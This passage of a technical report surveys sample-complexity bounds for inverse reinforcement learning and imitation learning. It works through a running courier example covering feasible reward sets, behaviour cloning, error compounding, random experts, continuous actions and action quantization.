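The uniform-sampling algorithm that nearly attains the lower bound samples every combination of state, action and step once, updates its estimates, and repeats until its error bound is below ε everywhere. For the courier, however, its guarantee is about 3 trillion samples, some 450,000 times the lower bound. In both results, halving ε requires about four times as many samples, but neither would help anyone plan how many samples to collect.

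### Assumptions that can make the problem harder

Restrictions on the reward can remove ambiguity, but they can also make the feasible set impossible to estimate when the expert makes no mistakes. Metelli and colleagues show this with three examples.

In one of them, the reward depends only on the place. Suppose the courier chooses once between north and east. East leads to the harbour or the hill with equal probability. North leads to the harbour with a probability very close to one half, and the courier always goes north. If that probability is slightly above one half, the courier must like the harbour at least as much as the hill. If it is slightly below, the opposite holds. An arbitrarily small error in estimating the probability can therefore reverse the conclusion, and the feasible sets in the two cases are at least 1 apart. No finite number of samples is enough for every version of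 the district, because for any number, some version has a probability too close to one half for that many samples to show reliably which side it is on.

An unrestricted reward avoids this because a small change in the reward for going north can offset a small error about traffic. Metelli and colleagues find similar jumps when the reward must stay the same at every step and when the expert's action must be better than the others by a fixed margin. The H³SA bound is large, but it applies to a class of rewards that can at least be estimated.

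### What the courier has to answer

The other half of the problem is finding out which actions the expert takes. By the calculation in the first section, 2,000 labels are enough if the courier always makes the same move at a given corner and step.

The learner needs more labels if the courier sometimes varies the move. An expert who makes no mistakes varies only between equally good actions, so every action the expert takes is optimal, no matter how often the expert takes it. The learner has to see each of these actions at least once, so Metelli and colleagues assume a known number π_min, the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert plays any action.

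Their hard case compares a courier who always goes north at some corner with one who goes north 75% of the time and east 25% of the time. For the courier who varies, north and east must be exactly equally good. A reward of 1 for north and −1 for east fits the other courier but is at least 1 away from every reward that fits this one. The gap is the same whatever accuracy the learner wants, which is why ε doesn't appear in the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ of success, the learner needs on average at least

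SH ln(1/δ) / (8 ln(1/(1 − π_min)))

expert labels. With π_min = 0.25, this is about 4,000 for the courier's district.

This bound is also loose. At a single corner and step, the chance that n labels never show the move east is 0.75 to the power of n, so it takes 17 labels to bring it below 1%. With 48 labels at every corner and step, or 96,000 in total, a learner can be 99% sure of having seen every move the courier ever makes. The number of labels the learner needs from the courier in the worst case therefore lies between 4,000 and 96,000, compared with at least 7 million samples of the environment. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 would make the environment bound a hundred times larger but would not change the bound on labels.

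The human has to provide so many labels because some actions are rare. If π_min is 0.01, the lower bound rises to about 115,000 labels, and it grows without limit as π_min approaches zero. Many of these labels are needed only because each one reveals a single move. A courier who could list every acceptable move at a corner would need to give only 2,000 answers, even if some of those moves were very rare in practice.

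### A goal with only a few unknowns

These bounds grow with S because the reward can be any table of numbers. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead assumes the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as deliveries made, hills climbed and bridges crossed. The learner knows the environment and has N complete demonstrations from an entropy-regularised expert, whose choices follow the noisy model of the previous section. The paper uses β for the temperature, which is the reciprocal of β in this report.

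If the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct, the squared error in the weights is of order d/(βN), and the lower bound has the same order. For large enough N, every estimator has at least a one-half chance of an error this large for some expert. This holds even if the learner knows that the true weights lie within an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of a given point. Such a bound is called local, and it is more informative than an ordinary worst-case bound because hard cases exist near every possible goal, not only in specially built tasks.

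The error in this result is measured in the Hessian norm, which weights each direction of error by how strongly it affects behaviour, unlike the ordinary distance between two lists of weights. To compute it, we treat the error as a reward. For each move in a round, we find how much better or worse the move would be under that reward than the expert's average choice, and add up these amounts. The squared norm is β times the average square of this total over the expert's rounds. The norm is zero if the only error is in the weight on rainy weather, or if the weights differ only by potential shaping. Errors that behaviour cannot reveal therefore don't count, so the theorem does not contradict the results on identifiability.

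The norm also gives little weight to directions that behaviour reveals only faintly. Suppose the courier chooses only between the canal street and the main street, with β = 1, and the learner wants to estimate how much more the canal street is worth. If the courier takes the canal street half the time, the standard error after 1,000 observations is about 0.06. If the courier takes it 99% of the time, the standard error is about 0.32, because most of the information about the size of the preference comes from the rare exceptions. Matching the precision of the first estimate would take 25 times as many observations. In the Hessian norm, the average squared error with 1,000 observations is 1/1,000 in both cases.

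The norm does measure how well the learner predicts behaviour. For large N, the average KL divergence between the expert's rounds and those of the recovered policy is about d/(2N). With three features and 300 demonstrations, this is 0.005. By Pinsker's inequality, the learner then misjudges the probability of any event in a round by at most about 5 percentage points on average. The estimate d/(2N) doesn't depend on the number of street corners or the length of the round. It holds only when N is large enough, and N must be larger if some feature has very little influence on the expert's choices. If the true goal is not a weighted sum of the chosen features, the learner approaches the best approximation those features allow.

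When the dynamics are random, the upper and lower bounds may no longer match. The method behind the upper bound compares the feature totals in the demonstrations with those that a candidate reward would produce. If traffic pushed the courier uphill more often than usual, the totals include these extra climbs, and the learner partly mistakes chance for a preference for hills. Maximum likelihood avoids this error because it scores only the courier's choices, given where the courier was. It should be more statistically accurate, but the optimisation problem is no longer convex, so a computer may not be able to find the best fit efficiently. It is an open question whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical.

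### Learning from a fixed set of records

The bounds for the feasible set apply to a learner that can sample any action at any corner and step. In practice, the learner often has only records that someone else collected. Records of the courier's own rounds show where the courier's moves led, but not where other moves would have led. A courier who never turns east at some corner may dislike the street, or may know that it is a dead end. More recordings of the same behaviour cannot show which explanation is right.

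*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) therefore replaces the feasible set with two sets that the records can determine. The inner set contains the rewards that explain the expert's behaviour in every environment consistent with the recorded part. The outer set contains the rewards that explain it in at least one such environment. A reward with a heavy penalty for turning east can belong to the inner set, because it explains the courier's behaviour wherever the street leads. A reward indifferent to the street may belong only to the outer set. With high probability, the paper's algorithm, PIRLO, produces an estimate of the inner set that contains only rewards belonging to it, and an estimate of the outer set that contains all of its rewards.

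Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, keep the usual feasible set but weaken the guarantee. They require accuracy only for policies that stay in situations the records cover well, and they lower the estimated reward wherever the data are thin. The number of samples needed is then polynomial and grows as coverage gets worse, and their lower bounds show that it is close to the best possible. The courier's old delivery records may therefore support a reward good enough for planning similar rounds, but the guarantee does not cover a plan that relies on streets the courier avoided.

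### Too many states to list

The bounds for the feasible set grow at least in proportion to S, so estimating the set is impractical for a street map with a million corners, even if the learner can explore freely. Structure helped for the reward with three features, but Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that the structure of linear MDPs alone is not enough to estimate the feasible set efficiently. In a linear MDP, a limited number of known features determine both the rewards and the transition probabilities. The difficulty is that a reward is excluded from the set if even one move at one obscure corner is suboptimal under it, however slightly.

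They therefore replace the yes-or-no test of whether a reward is feasible with a graded measure, which they call rewards compatibility. It is the value of the best policy under a candidate reward minus the value of the expert's policy under the same reward. A difference of zero means that the reward is feasible, and a small positive difference means that the expert's policy would be nearly optimal if this were the true reward. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without using any particular reward. Given a candidate, it then estimates both values and accepts the candidate if the difference is below a chosen threshold. In linear MDPs, the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on the number of states.

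This test needs only a modest number of demonstrations when there is one candidate to check. A round's total reward lies between −20 and 20, so by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 1,060 demonstrations are enough to estimate the courier's average total to within 2 with 99% confidence. The number is the same whether the district has 100 corners or a million. Checking many candidates against the same demonstrations requires more of them, because the estimate must be accurate for all the candidates at once.

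For tasks small enough to describe in a table, CATY-IRL is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli also prove that reward-free exploration, in which an agent studies an environment before anyone gives it a goal, has the same worst-case rate. IRL therefore needs many samples because the agent must learn the environment well enough to plan for any goal. Compatibility doesn't reduce the ambiguity about the person's goals, however, because the zero reward is perfectly compatible with every expert.

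## Copying the behaviour: how task length sets the number of demonstrations

An agent that only has to match the courier's performance does not need to work out every goal that could explain the courier's rounds. In imitation learning, the agent's error is only the reward it loses compared with the courier. Most of the theory scales each step's reward to between 0 and 1, so a 20-step round earns at most 20, and a loss of 1 is 5% of that maximum.

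### Matching totals instead of moves

The early guarantees were for learners that copy results rather than moves. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, with unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The value of a policy then depends only on its feature totals, the average discounted amount of each feature it collects. If a learner's totals are within ε of the courier's, its value is at most ε lower whatever the weights are, so it doesn't have to find the true weights.

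Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It looks for the weights under which the courier's totals beat those of every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It repeats this until the margin is small enough. It can then mix the listed policies, picking one at random at the start of each round, so that the average totals match the courier's. The planning relies on known transition probabilities, and the demonstrations serve only to estimate the courier's totals. To lose at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

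2k ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

demonstrations. These tasks have no fixed end, and 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the task length H.

Three years later, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treated the problem as a game in which one player chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make that policy compare worst with the expert's. If the other sources of error are negligible, their method needs 18 ln(2k/δ)/(ε(1 − γ))² demonstrations. The factor k disappears because the weights add up to 1, so the error in value is at most the largest error in any one feature total. Abbeel and Ng had combined the errors of all the features. Syed and Schapire believe the same saving applies to the older algorithm, which would mean that only the analysis improved. Because of the constant 18, their formula gives a smaller number than Abbeel and Ng's only when there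 are more than nine features.

Another advantage of the game is that its solution can outperform the courier, for example by leaving out a needless hill, if the learner knows whether more of each feature is good or bad. A learner that only matches the courier's totals will do neither much better nor much worse than the courier.

Both formulas give very loose upper bounds. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares divided into 64 regions, about a tenth of which carried a reward. With one feature per region, coming within 5% of the maximum total with 99% confidence takes about 480,000 demonstrations by their formula and about 68,000 by Syed and Schapire's. In the experiment, a few demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert's performance. A learner that copied the expert's moves on squares it had seen, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. In a driving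 simulator, one two-minute demonstration per style was enough to reproduce five driving styles, including hitting as many cars as possible, though Abbeel and Ng could judge the likeness only qualitatively. These results do not show how many demonstrations are necessary.

### One wrong turn

A learner that knows neither the features nor the streets can still copy the moves. But one wrong move may take it to a corner where the courier never was at that step. It then has no recorded move to copy, so it is likely to go wrong again, a problem called error compounding.

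Suppose the learner has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and earns nothing from its first mistake on. On average, it loses 2.0 steps' worth of reward in a 20-step round and 7.2 in a 40-step round. If each mistake lost it only that step's reward, the average losses would be 0.2 and 0.4. When mistakes are rare enough, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the loss, as in Ross and Bagnell's example.

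Rajaraman and colleagues construct a task in which every learner with N demonstrations has an error rate of order S/N, rather than the fixed error rate of that example. In the courier's terms, one of the 100 states is a motorway without exits, and the other 99 are corners. Of these corners, 98 are rare, and each comes up with probability 1/(N + 1) at every step. The last corner takes the remaining probability. At each corner and step, only one of the four moves is right, and knowing the right move at other corners or steps doesn't help the learner identify it. The right move earns 1 and leads to a new random corner. Any other move leads to the motorway, where the learner earns nothing until the round ends. The courier always makes the right move and earns 20.

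The task is hard because the rare corners come up too seldom for the demonstrations to cover them all, but often enough for the learner to meet them. Each rare corner has about a 37% chance of being absent from all N records of a given step, so at each step the learner has a chance of about 36/N of standing at a corner with no recorded move. There it can only guess, and three guesses out of four end on the motorway.

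This can happen at any of the H steps, and each time the learner loses up to H steps of reward, so the average loss is at least of order SH²/N. Asking the courier for advice during practice rounds doesn't improve this worst case, because a learner on the motorway has nothing useful to ask.

Behaviour cloning achieves the same order. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, for a deterministic expert, a learner that copies every recorded move and acts arbitrarily elsewhere loses at most 4SH²/(9N) on average. So no other method can beat copying by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

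For the courier, SH² is 100 × 400, so reducing the loss to 1 takes on the order of 40,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants. When the constants are included, any learner with fewer than about 5,500 demonstrations loses more than 1 in some version of the motorway task. About 17,800 are enough for plain copying to lose at most 1 on average in any district of this size.

Both numbers are far above the 100 demonstrations estimated by counting bits. That estimate assumed each round could supply 40 bits about the policy. In the motorway task with 5,500 demonstrations, an average round passes through fewer than 0.4 rare corners and otherwise repeats the common one, so it supplies less than one bit. The number of demonstrations needed here depends on how often the rare corners come up, so recording each round in more detail would not reduce it.

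A wrong turn in a real district usually adds a detour but doesn't ruin the whole round. The learner can recover only if it knows how to get back on the route, and a courier who never makes a wrong turn doesn't demonstrate how to do that.

### Knowing the streets

A learner that knows the transition probabilities can work out some of this for itself. Rajaraman and colleagues propose an algorithm, Mimic-MD, that splits the demonstrations into two halves. It copies the courier's move at each corner where the first half shows one. It uses the second half to estimate how often the courier, after passing through a corner missing from the first half, reaches each corner and makes each move there. It then chooses its moves at the missing corners so that its own rounds match these frequencies as closely as possible.

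Without the transition probabilities, the learner couldn't compute where its choices would take it. Maximum likelihood doesn't help either, because every way of filling the gaps gives the recorded moves the same probability.

Mimic-MD's loss is of order SH^(3/2)/N, which reduces the number of demonstrations needed in the courier example from 40,000 to about 8,900. The lower bound is of order SH/N, or 2,000 demonstrations. It comes from a task in which the courier stays at one corner for the whole round. A learner that starts at an unrecorded corner has to guess what to do there, even with a perfect map. Rajaraman and colleagues left open the gap of √H between the two bounds.

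These orders leave out large constants. The proof for Mimic-MD gives a loss of at most 16SH^(3/2)/(3N), which is below the guarantee for plain copying only if the task has more than 144 steps. For the courier, this bound works out to about 47,700 demonstrations, compared with 17,800 for plain copying. Mimic-MD may well need fewer than plain copying in practice, but the theorems don't prove it for a round this short.

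### Counting policies instead of steps

In the motorway task, the right move at a corner on step 3 gives no hint about the right move at the same corner on step 4. Few real tasks are like that, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show how much depends on it. They describe what the learner knows in advance by a set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's. The learner picks the candidate with the smallest log loss, which means the one that gives the recorded moves the highest probability. Engineers commonly train neural networks to imitate in this way, and language models learn to predict text by the same rule. If the expert is deterministic and the total reward of a round lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner loses at most

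8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / N,

where |Π| is the number of candidates. The length of the task does not appear.

A simpler argument shows why when all the candidates are deterministic. Let p be the probability that a candidate disagrees with the courier at least once in a round. In all other rounds it earns what the courier earns, so its average loss is at most pR. This probability is the same whether the courier or the candidate is driving, because both follow the same route until they first disagree. A candidate agrees with all N recorded rounds with probability (1 − p)^N, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that still fits the records has p at most ln(|Π|/δ)/N.

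Older analyses bounded the share of wrong moves and then multiplied by H to allow for compounding. Each step can be tight by itself, but together they can overstate the loss by a factor of H. When a candidate's mistakes are spread over many rounds, they compound, but each demonstration also offers many chances to detect them. Mistakes concentrated in a few rounds take longer to detect but can affect only those rounds.

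The table applies the simpler argument to the courier with 99% confidence. The loss is 5% of the maximum in both columns.

| What the learner knows about the courier's policy | Enough for a 20-step round (loss of 1) | Enough for a 40-step round (loss of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| It is one of 1,000 known routines | 230 | 230 |
| It is the same at every step | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Nothing | 56,000 | 111,000 |

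The last row agrees with Rajaraman and colleagues' bound up to a factor of ln A. If the courier may make a separate choice at every corner and step, ln|Π| is SH ln A. The total reward is at most H, so the loss is of order SH² ln A/N. One factor of H comes from the reward at stake in a round, and the other from the number of separate choices to learn. For a given loss relative to the total reward, a longer task therefore needs more demonstrations only to the extent that it adds separate choices to learn.

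The factor for the reward at stake cannot be removed. Foster and colleagues prove that when each step can give a reward of up to 1, every learner loses reward on the order of H/N in some task, even if it knows the expert follows one of only two policies.

The favourable result depends on the set of candidates containing the expert's policy. If even the closest candidate makes a wrong move on a small share ε of steps, choosing the candidate with the fewest wrong moves can lose on the order of RHε, so errors compound again. Training that stops short of the best candidate can have the same effect. With log loss, the extra loss is only R times the remaining training error, but that error is summed over the round, so a small shortfall at every step adds up.

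Foster and colleagues also tested the theory by training neural networks to copy other networks. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, they varied the length of the task from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total stayed at about 1. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the loss hardly changed with length for the walking figure and fell in BeamRider, possibly because longer recordings contain more moves. When the task was to close brackets in the right order, the loss grew with length. The expert network's weights also grew, a rough sign that longer bracket sequences require a more complicated policy.

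These results fit the theory, but the conditions were favourable. Each learner had the same architecture as the expert it copied, so a perfect copy was always among its candidates, which nobody can ensure when the expert is a person.

### An expert who varies the route

When the expert is deterministic, one contradictory move is enough to eliminate a candidate. If the courier chooses partly at random, no single observation can eliminate a candidate that gives every move some probability, so the learner has to compare frequencies.

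Suppose the first move decides the whole round. One street leads to a total of 20 and the other to nothing, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The courier takes the canal street either 52.5% or 47.5% of the time. A learner that copies the wrong habit can lose 20 × 0.05 = 1 on average. Telling the habits apart takes about 2,200 rounds, as in the first section's canal-street example, and four times as many if the possible loss is halved. If the courier always took the same street, one round would be enough to learn the habit.

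The general bound of Foster and colleagues for random experts is, for large N, of order

√(σ² ln(|Π|/δ) / N).

Here σ² measures how much the courier's random choices matter. It is the average squared difference between the value of the chosen move and the average value of the courier's moves at that point, summed over the steps of the round. For a deterministic expert, σ² is zero and the bound recovers the faster rate, up to a factor of ln N. In the worst case, σ² is of order H², so even choosing between two candidate policies can take on the order of H²/ε² demonstrations, whatever the method. If no single move changes the value of the rest of the round by more than 1, σ² is at most H. For the courier, that is 20 instead of 400, which reduces the main term in the bound on the number of demonstrations to a twentieth.

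Rajaraman and colleagues earlier obtained a much faster rate, SH² ln N/N, for random experts too. Their learner plays each move as often as it appears in the records, and their bound applies to the average loss over all the sets of records it might have received. In the street example, this learner copies too high a share in some sets of records and too low a share in others, and its average loss is exactly zero. But a firm that trains one agent has only one set of records, and that agent's loss may be well above the average. Foster and colleagues show that a rate of 1/N cannot be guaranteed for a single set of records, even with only a constant probability of success.

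### Watching without seeing the moves

Sometimes the records don't include the moves, as when a video shows where a car goes but not what the driver does with the controls. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) studies this case in linear MDPs. The learner sees only the reward's features at randomly sampled moments of the expert's behaviour, but it can practise in the environment. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the reward weights in favour of the expert and then improves the learner's policy for those weights, much as in Syed and Schapire's game.

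With weights of size at most 1, this learner needs on the order of H²/ε² observations of the expert, where H is again 1/(1 − γ). For the courier, that is about 400, ignoring constants and logarithms, and each observation is a single moment rather than a whole round. But the algorithm may also need on the order of d³H^(9/2) ln A/ε² practice episodes, where d is the number of features that describe rewards and transitions. With ten features, that is about a billion.

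Much of that may be avoidable, since the lower bound that Moulin and colleagues prove is only of order dH²/ε², or 4,000. But some practice is necessary even if the learner has unlimited observations of the expert. Seeing that the courier keeps arriving at the harbour doesn't show which move leads there, so the learner has to find out by trying. Behaviour cloning needs no practice because the learner has the recorded moves and can copy them without knowing where they lead.

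### Planning less far ahead

Some learners imitate by inferring a reward and then planning with it. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that when demonstrations are scarce, such a learner often does better if it plans less far ahead than the expert does. Let T₀ = 1/(1 − γ₀) be the expert's horizon and T the shorter effective horizon that the learner uses. If rewards are at most 1, their bound on the loss can be written as

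2T² √(ln(S|Π_T|/2δ) / (2N)) + (T₀ − T),

where N counts recorded moves, not rounds, and |Π_T| is the number of policies that are optimal for some allowed reward at horizon T. The term with the square root reflects errors in the inferred reward, which do more damage the further ahead the learner plans. T₀ − T is the cost of ignoring distant rewards.

Xu and colleagues attribute the benefit of a short horizon to a smaller |Π_T|, which leaves the learner fewer ways to overfit. But a shorter horizon can shrink |Π_T| only if the allowed rewards are restricted. If each state and action can have any reward, every deterministic policy is optimal at every horizon for the reward that gives 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other, so |Π_T| never changes. A short horizon then lowers the bound only through the factor T².

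That factor matters. Suppose the courier's policy is the same at every step, T₀ is 20, and all 4^100 such policies are candidates. With 2,000 recorded rounds, or 40,000 moves, the bound is lowest at a horizon of about 6 steps, where it guarantees a loss of at most 17 with 99% confidence. At the full horizon of 20 it gives 34, which is more than the largest possible loss. The best horizon under the bound grows with the square root of the number of recorded moves, and reaches 20 only after about 23,500 rounds. Even a guarantee of 17 is too weak to be useful, so the calculation supports the direction of the effect but not any particular choice of horizon.

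Xu and colleagues extended two standard IRL algorithms, one based on linear programming and one on maximum entropy, to learn the horizon together with the reward. They used cross-validation, which scores each candidate horizon on demonstrations held back from training. Experiments on four tasks supported the predicted trade-off between the two kinds of error.

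## The number of actions available

Increasing the number of actions, A, makes some of these problems harder and leaves others unchanged. Metelli and colleagues' lower bound for the feasible reward set grows in proportion to A. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for a courier who may take any action in any state grows with log A, and Rajaraman and colleagues' guarantee for plain copying doesn't depend on A. These results are compatible because the learner's task is different in each.

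Suppose the courier chooses the next stop from 100 addresses at each step, instead of one of four directions, and the task is otherwise the same.

| What the learner must do | Growth with A | 4 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn where every action leads (environment samples, lower bound) | A | 7.0 million | 174 million |
| Identify the policy from comparisons (lower bound) | log A | 4,000 | 13,300 |
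| Identify the policy from demonstrations (lower bound) | none | 100 | 100 |
| Copy recorded actions and lose at most 1 on average (demonstrations that are enough) | none | 17,800 | 17,800 |

The number of environment samples needed grows in proportion to the number of actions, A, because samples of one action give no information about another. Learning about 99 untried actions therefore requires 33 times as many samples as learning about three.

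With A actions available, each entry in the policy takes log₂ A bits, by the count in the first section. A comparison still gives at most 1 bit, so the number of comparisons needed grows with log A. A demonstration can carry more bits when more actions are available, so the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with A.

A longer list of actions doesn't change how often a learner that copies reaches a corner missing from its records. It only makes a blind guess there slightly worse, wrong 99% of the time instead of 75%. For this courier, the log A term in Foster and colleagues' guarantee is therefore a by-product of the proof, since a guarantee for plain copying doesn't need it.

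Copying does require more demonstrations as A grows if the learner tries to estimate the probability of every action. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the error of this estimate shrinks only as √(A/N), so the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy is proportional to A. FAIL, an algorithm by Sun and colleagues for records that include the states but not the actions, also needs more data as A grows.

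### What one choice reveals

A person who always picks the best of A options gives the learner log₂ A bits per choice if every option was equally likely beforehand, and fewer otherwise. In general, the information in a choice equals its entropy. If the courier goes straight ahead 90% of the time and takes the other three directions equally often, each choice carries 0.63 bits instead of 2. Entropy is also a lower bound on the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to reveal a choice, and *Mode Estimation with Partial Feedback* (Arnal, Cabannes and Perchet, 2024) uses this to design efficient questions.

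Mistakes reduce the information further. In the Boltzmann model, which the next section examines, suppose one option is better than all the others by the same amount Δ, with βΔ = 2. The person is then e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to choose the best option as any other given option. With A options, the probability of choosing the best one is 7.4/(7.4 + A − 1), which falls as A grows.

| Options | Chance of choosing the best | Bits from a faultless choice | Bits from a noisy choice | Noisy choices needed to name the best with 95% reliability |
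|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.0 | 0.47 | 3 |
| 10 | 45% | 3.3 | 0.59 | about 15 |
| 100 | 7% | 6.6 | 0.11 | about 150 |

The last column is for a learner that names whichever option the person has chosen most often. Each noisy choice becomes more informative as the number of options grows, up to a peak of 0.68 bits with five options. Beyond five, the mediocre options make each choice less informative.

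Arnal and colleagues show how quickly the error of this learner falls. If the person chooses the best option with probability p₁ and its closest rival with probability p₂, the chance of confusing the two after n choices is at most exp(−nE), where

E = −ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²).

No method can improve on E without knowing more about the options. E is 0.43 with two options and 0.028 with 100. The printed bound on the total error has no factor for the number of rivals, so it is too low when there are many. For 150 choices among 100 options, it gives 1.5%, but the true error is about 5%. Multiplying the bound by A − 1 corrects this. Under the corrected bound, 7, 27 and 270 choices are enough for the three menus.

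These figures assume a number of choices fixed in advance. A learner that doesn't know how far ahead the best option is must also decide when it has seen enough. *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences* (Jain, Nair and colleagues, 2021) cites a lower bound by Shah and colleagues for this case. For 95% reliability, the bound is an average of 6.5 choices with two options, 13 with ten and 82 with 100. It rises because only choices of the best option or a given rival help to tell those two apart, and these make up all the choices with two options, 51% with ten and 8% with 100. The paper's own stopping rule, which compares only the two most frequent options, comes arbitrarily close to the lower bound as the allowed error shrinks.

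A learner can sometimes choose how many options to show. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) studies a learner that shows k of n options at a time and sees which one wins. To find an option that beats the best one with probability above ½ − ε, the learner needs on the order of (n/ε²) ln(1/δ) rounds in the worst case, regardless of k, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Competition within the menu offsets the gain from testing more options at once. If the person ranks the top m options on the menu, the number of rounds falls by a factor of about m. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) finds that menu size also makes no difference when the learner must rank all n options but sees only the winners.

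Dilution also depends on what counts as a separate option. Suppose the courier has two equally good ways past a park, one on the left and one on the right. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 50%. If the map then splits the right-hand way into nine almost identical paths, the model lowers the probability of going left to 10%, although the courier has not changed. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) proposes a model that avoids such a large drop. If most of the 100 options in the example were near-copies of one another, 7% would be a poor prediction of what a real person does.

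### Actions on a continuous scale

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so A is infinite and a learner can't expect to match the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a curve of limited steepness. From n exact points on the curve, a learner can estimate the rest with an error of order 1/n, but the estimate is almost never exactly right. The previous section's guarantees for copying are useless here because they depend on how often the learner's action differs from the expert's.

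The main result concerns a setting that looks easy. The expert and the environment are deterministic and smooth. The environment is also stable, both with the expert in control and with no one in control: t steps after a small nudge, its effect is at most Cρᵗ times its original size, with ρ below 1. The learner doesn't know the dynamics, can't practise, and must return a "simple" policy, in which the action depends only on the current state, the average action varies smoothly with the state, and any added randomness has the same distribution in every state.

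From N demonstrations, a learner can then match the expert's actions, in the states the expert visits, with an error of order N^(−s/k), where s describes how smooth the expert's behaviour is and k is the number of dimensions it depends on. But for every learner that returns simple policies, there is a case in which its loss when it acts for H steps is at least of order 1.05^H times this error, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is only 2.7 for 20 steps, but it is about 17,000 for 200 steps, which a robot that acts ten times a second takes in 20 seconds. Offsetting a factor of 17,000 takes 17,000 times as many demonstrations if s = k, and about 300 million times as many if k = 2s. Inferring a reward first doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem applies to any method that returns a simple policy.

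The hard case is like having two drone models that look identical in recordings of a pilot flying them. A drone can be at the wrong height or drift sideways, but the pilot never lets it drift, so the recordings show only height corrections. On both models, an error in height also pushes the drone sideways, and the pilot cancels this push. But on one model, the push is part of a feedback loop that would have stopped any drift. A learner that copies the pilot breaks this loop by cancelling the push, so it must correct drift directly, which the recordings never show.

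With one choice of numbers from their construction, each step then multiplies uncorrected drift by 1.5 on model 1 and by −0.875 on model 2. The pilots stop the drift in one step by adding −1.5 to the factor on model 1 and +0.875 on model 2. The learner doesn't know which model it has, and a smooth correction adds the same number to both factors. Its best compromise is −0.3125, which leaves factors of 1.19 and −1.19, so the drift grows by 19% a step on either model. The drift starts because some flights begin with a manoeuvre too complicated to learn exactly. Doing nothing would keep both drones stable, but it wouldn't imitate the pilot.

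### Which learners escape

A learner that knows the dynamics can restrict itself to policies that keep the drone stable. Without that knowledge, it can still escape this hard case by giving up one of the conditions for simplicity. Suppose drift doubles at each step and either keeps or reverses its direction, and the learner doesn't know which. Trying one correction and then the other removes the drift within two steps, although a wrong first try temporarily quadruples it. The learner could also infer from the previous step whether the drift reverses, or choose between the two corrections at random.

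In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations of the hard case, ordinary behaviour cloning drifted further as training went on, even while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Someone who checked the learner only against those demonstrations would therefore have missed the problem. Action chunking, in which the learner commits to several actions at a time, avoided the exponential growth in error.

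Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior*. Within a chunk, the learner doesn't react to its own errors, so a stable environment has time to shrink them. If the chunks are long enough, the learner's total error is at most a constant times its error on the states the expert visits, however long the task is. Quite short chunks are enough, but the learner must carry them out in full, because predicting several actions and executing only the first doesn't help.

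Chunking relies on an environment that is stable by itself. For environments that are stable only under the expert's control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that any learner, simple or not, can face a loss of order 2^H times its error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling, if the state has enough dimensions. Over 20 steps, that factor is about a million. Avoiding this requires different demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations and record the expert's intended actions, so the learner sees how the expert recovers. They leave the other demonstrations undisturbed because noise also shifts the route away from the one the learner should follow. If the expert's states are already spread widely enough, plain behaviour cloning works, and Simchowitz and colleagues prove that its error grows by at most a factor proportional to H.

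*Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* (2026) shows that an arbitrarily small cloning error can grow into a large one when controlling a plasma, even if the expert keeps the plasma stable. In a linear system with finitely many dimensions, by contrast, a small enough cloning error guarantees stability if the demonstrations cover the states well enough.

### Rounding actions into bins

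Engineers often round each action to one of a finite number of bins, so that a model designed to predict words can predict actions. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, separate the loss from having too few demonstrations from the loss due to rounding, which more demonstrations can't remove. Suppose rounding changes an action by at most ε_q, the environment is stable, and the probabilities of the bins change gradually from one state to the next. If the expert acts partly at random, the loss is at most of order

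H √(ln(|Π|/δ)/N) + H²ε_q,

where |Π| is again the number of candidate policies. For an action between −1 and 1 and a 20-step task, the rounding term is 4 with 100 equal bins and 2 with 200, ignoring constants. The extra bins cost little in demonstrations. Even if the learner may pick any bin at each of 100 states and 20 steps, ln|Π| rises by only 15%.

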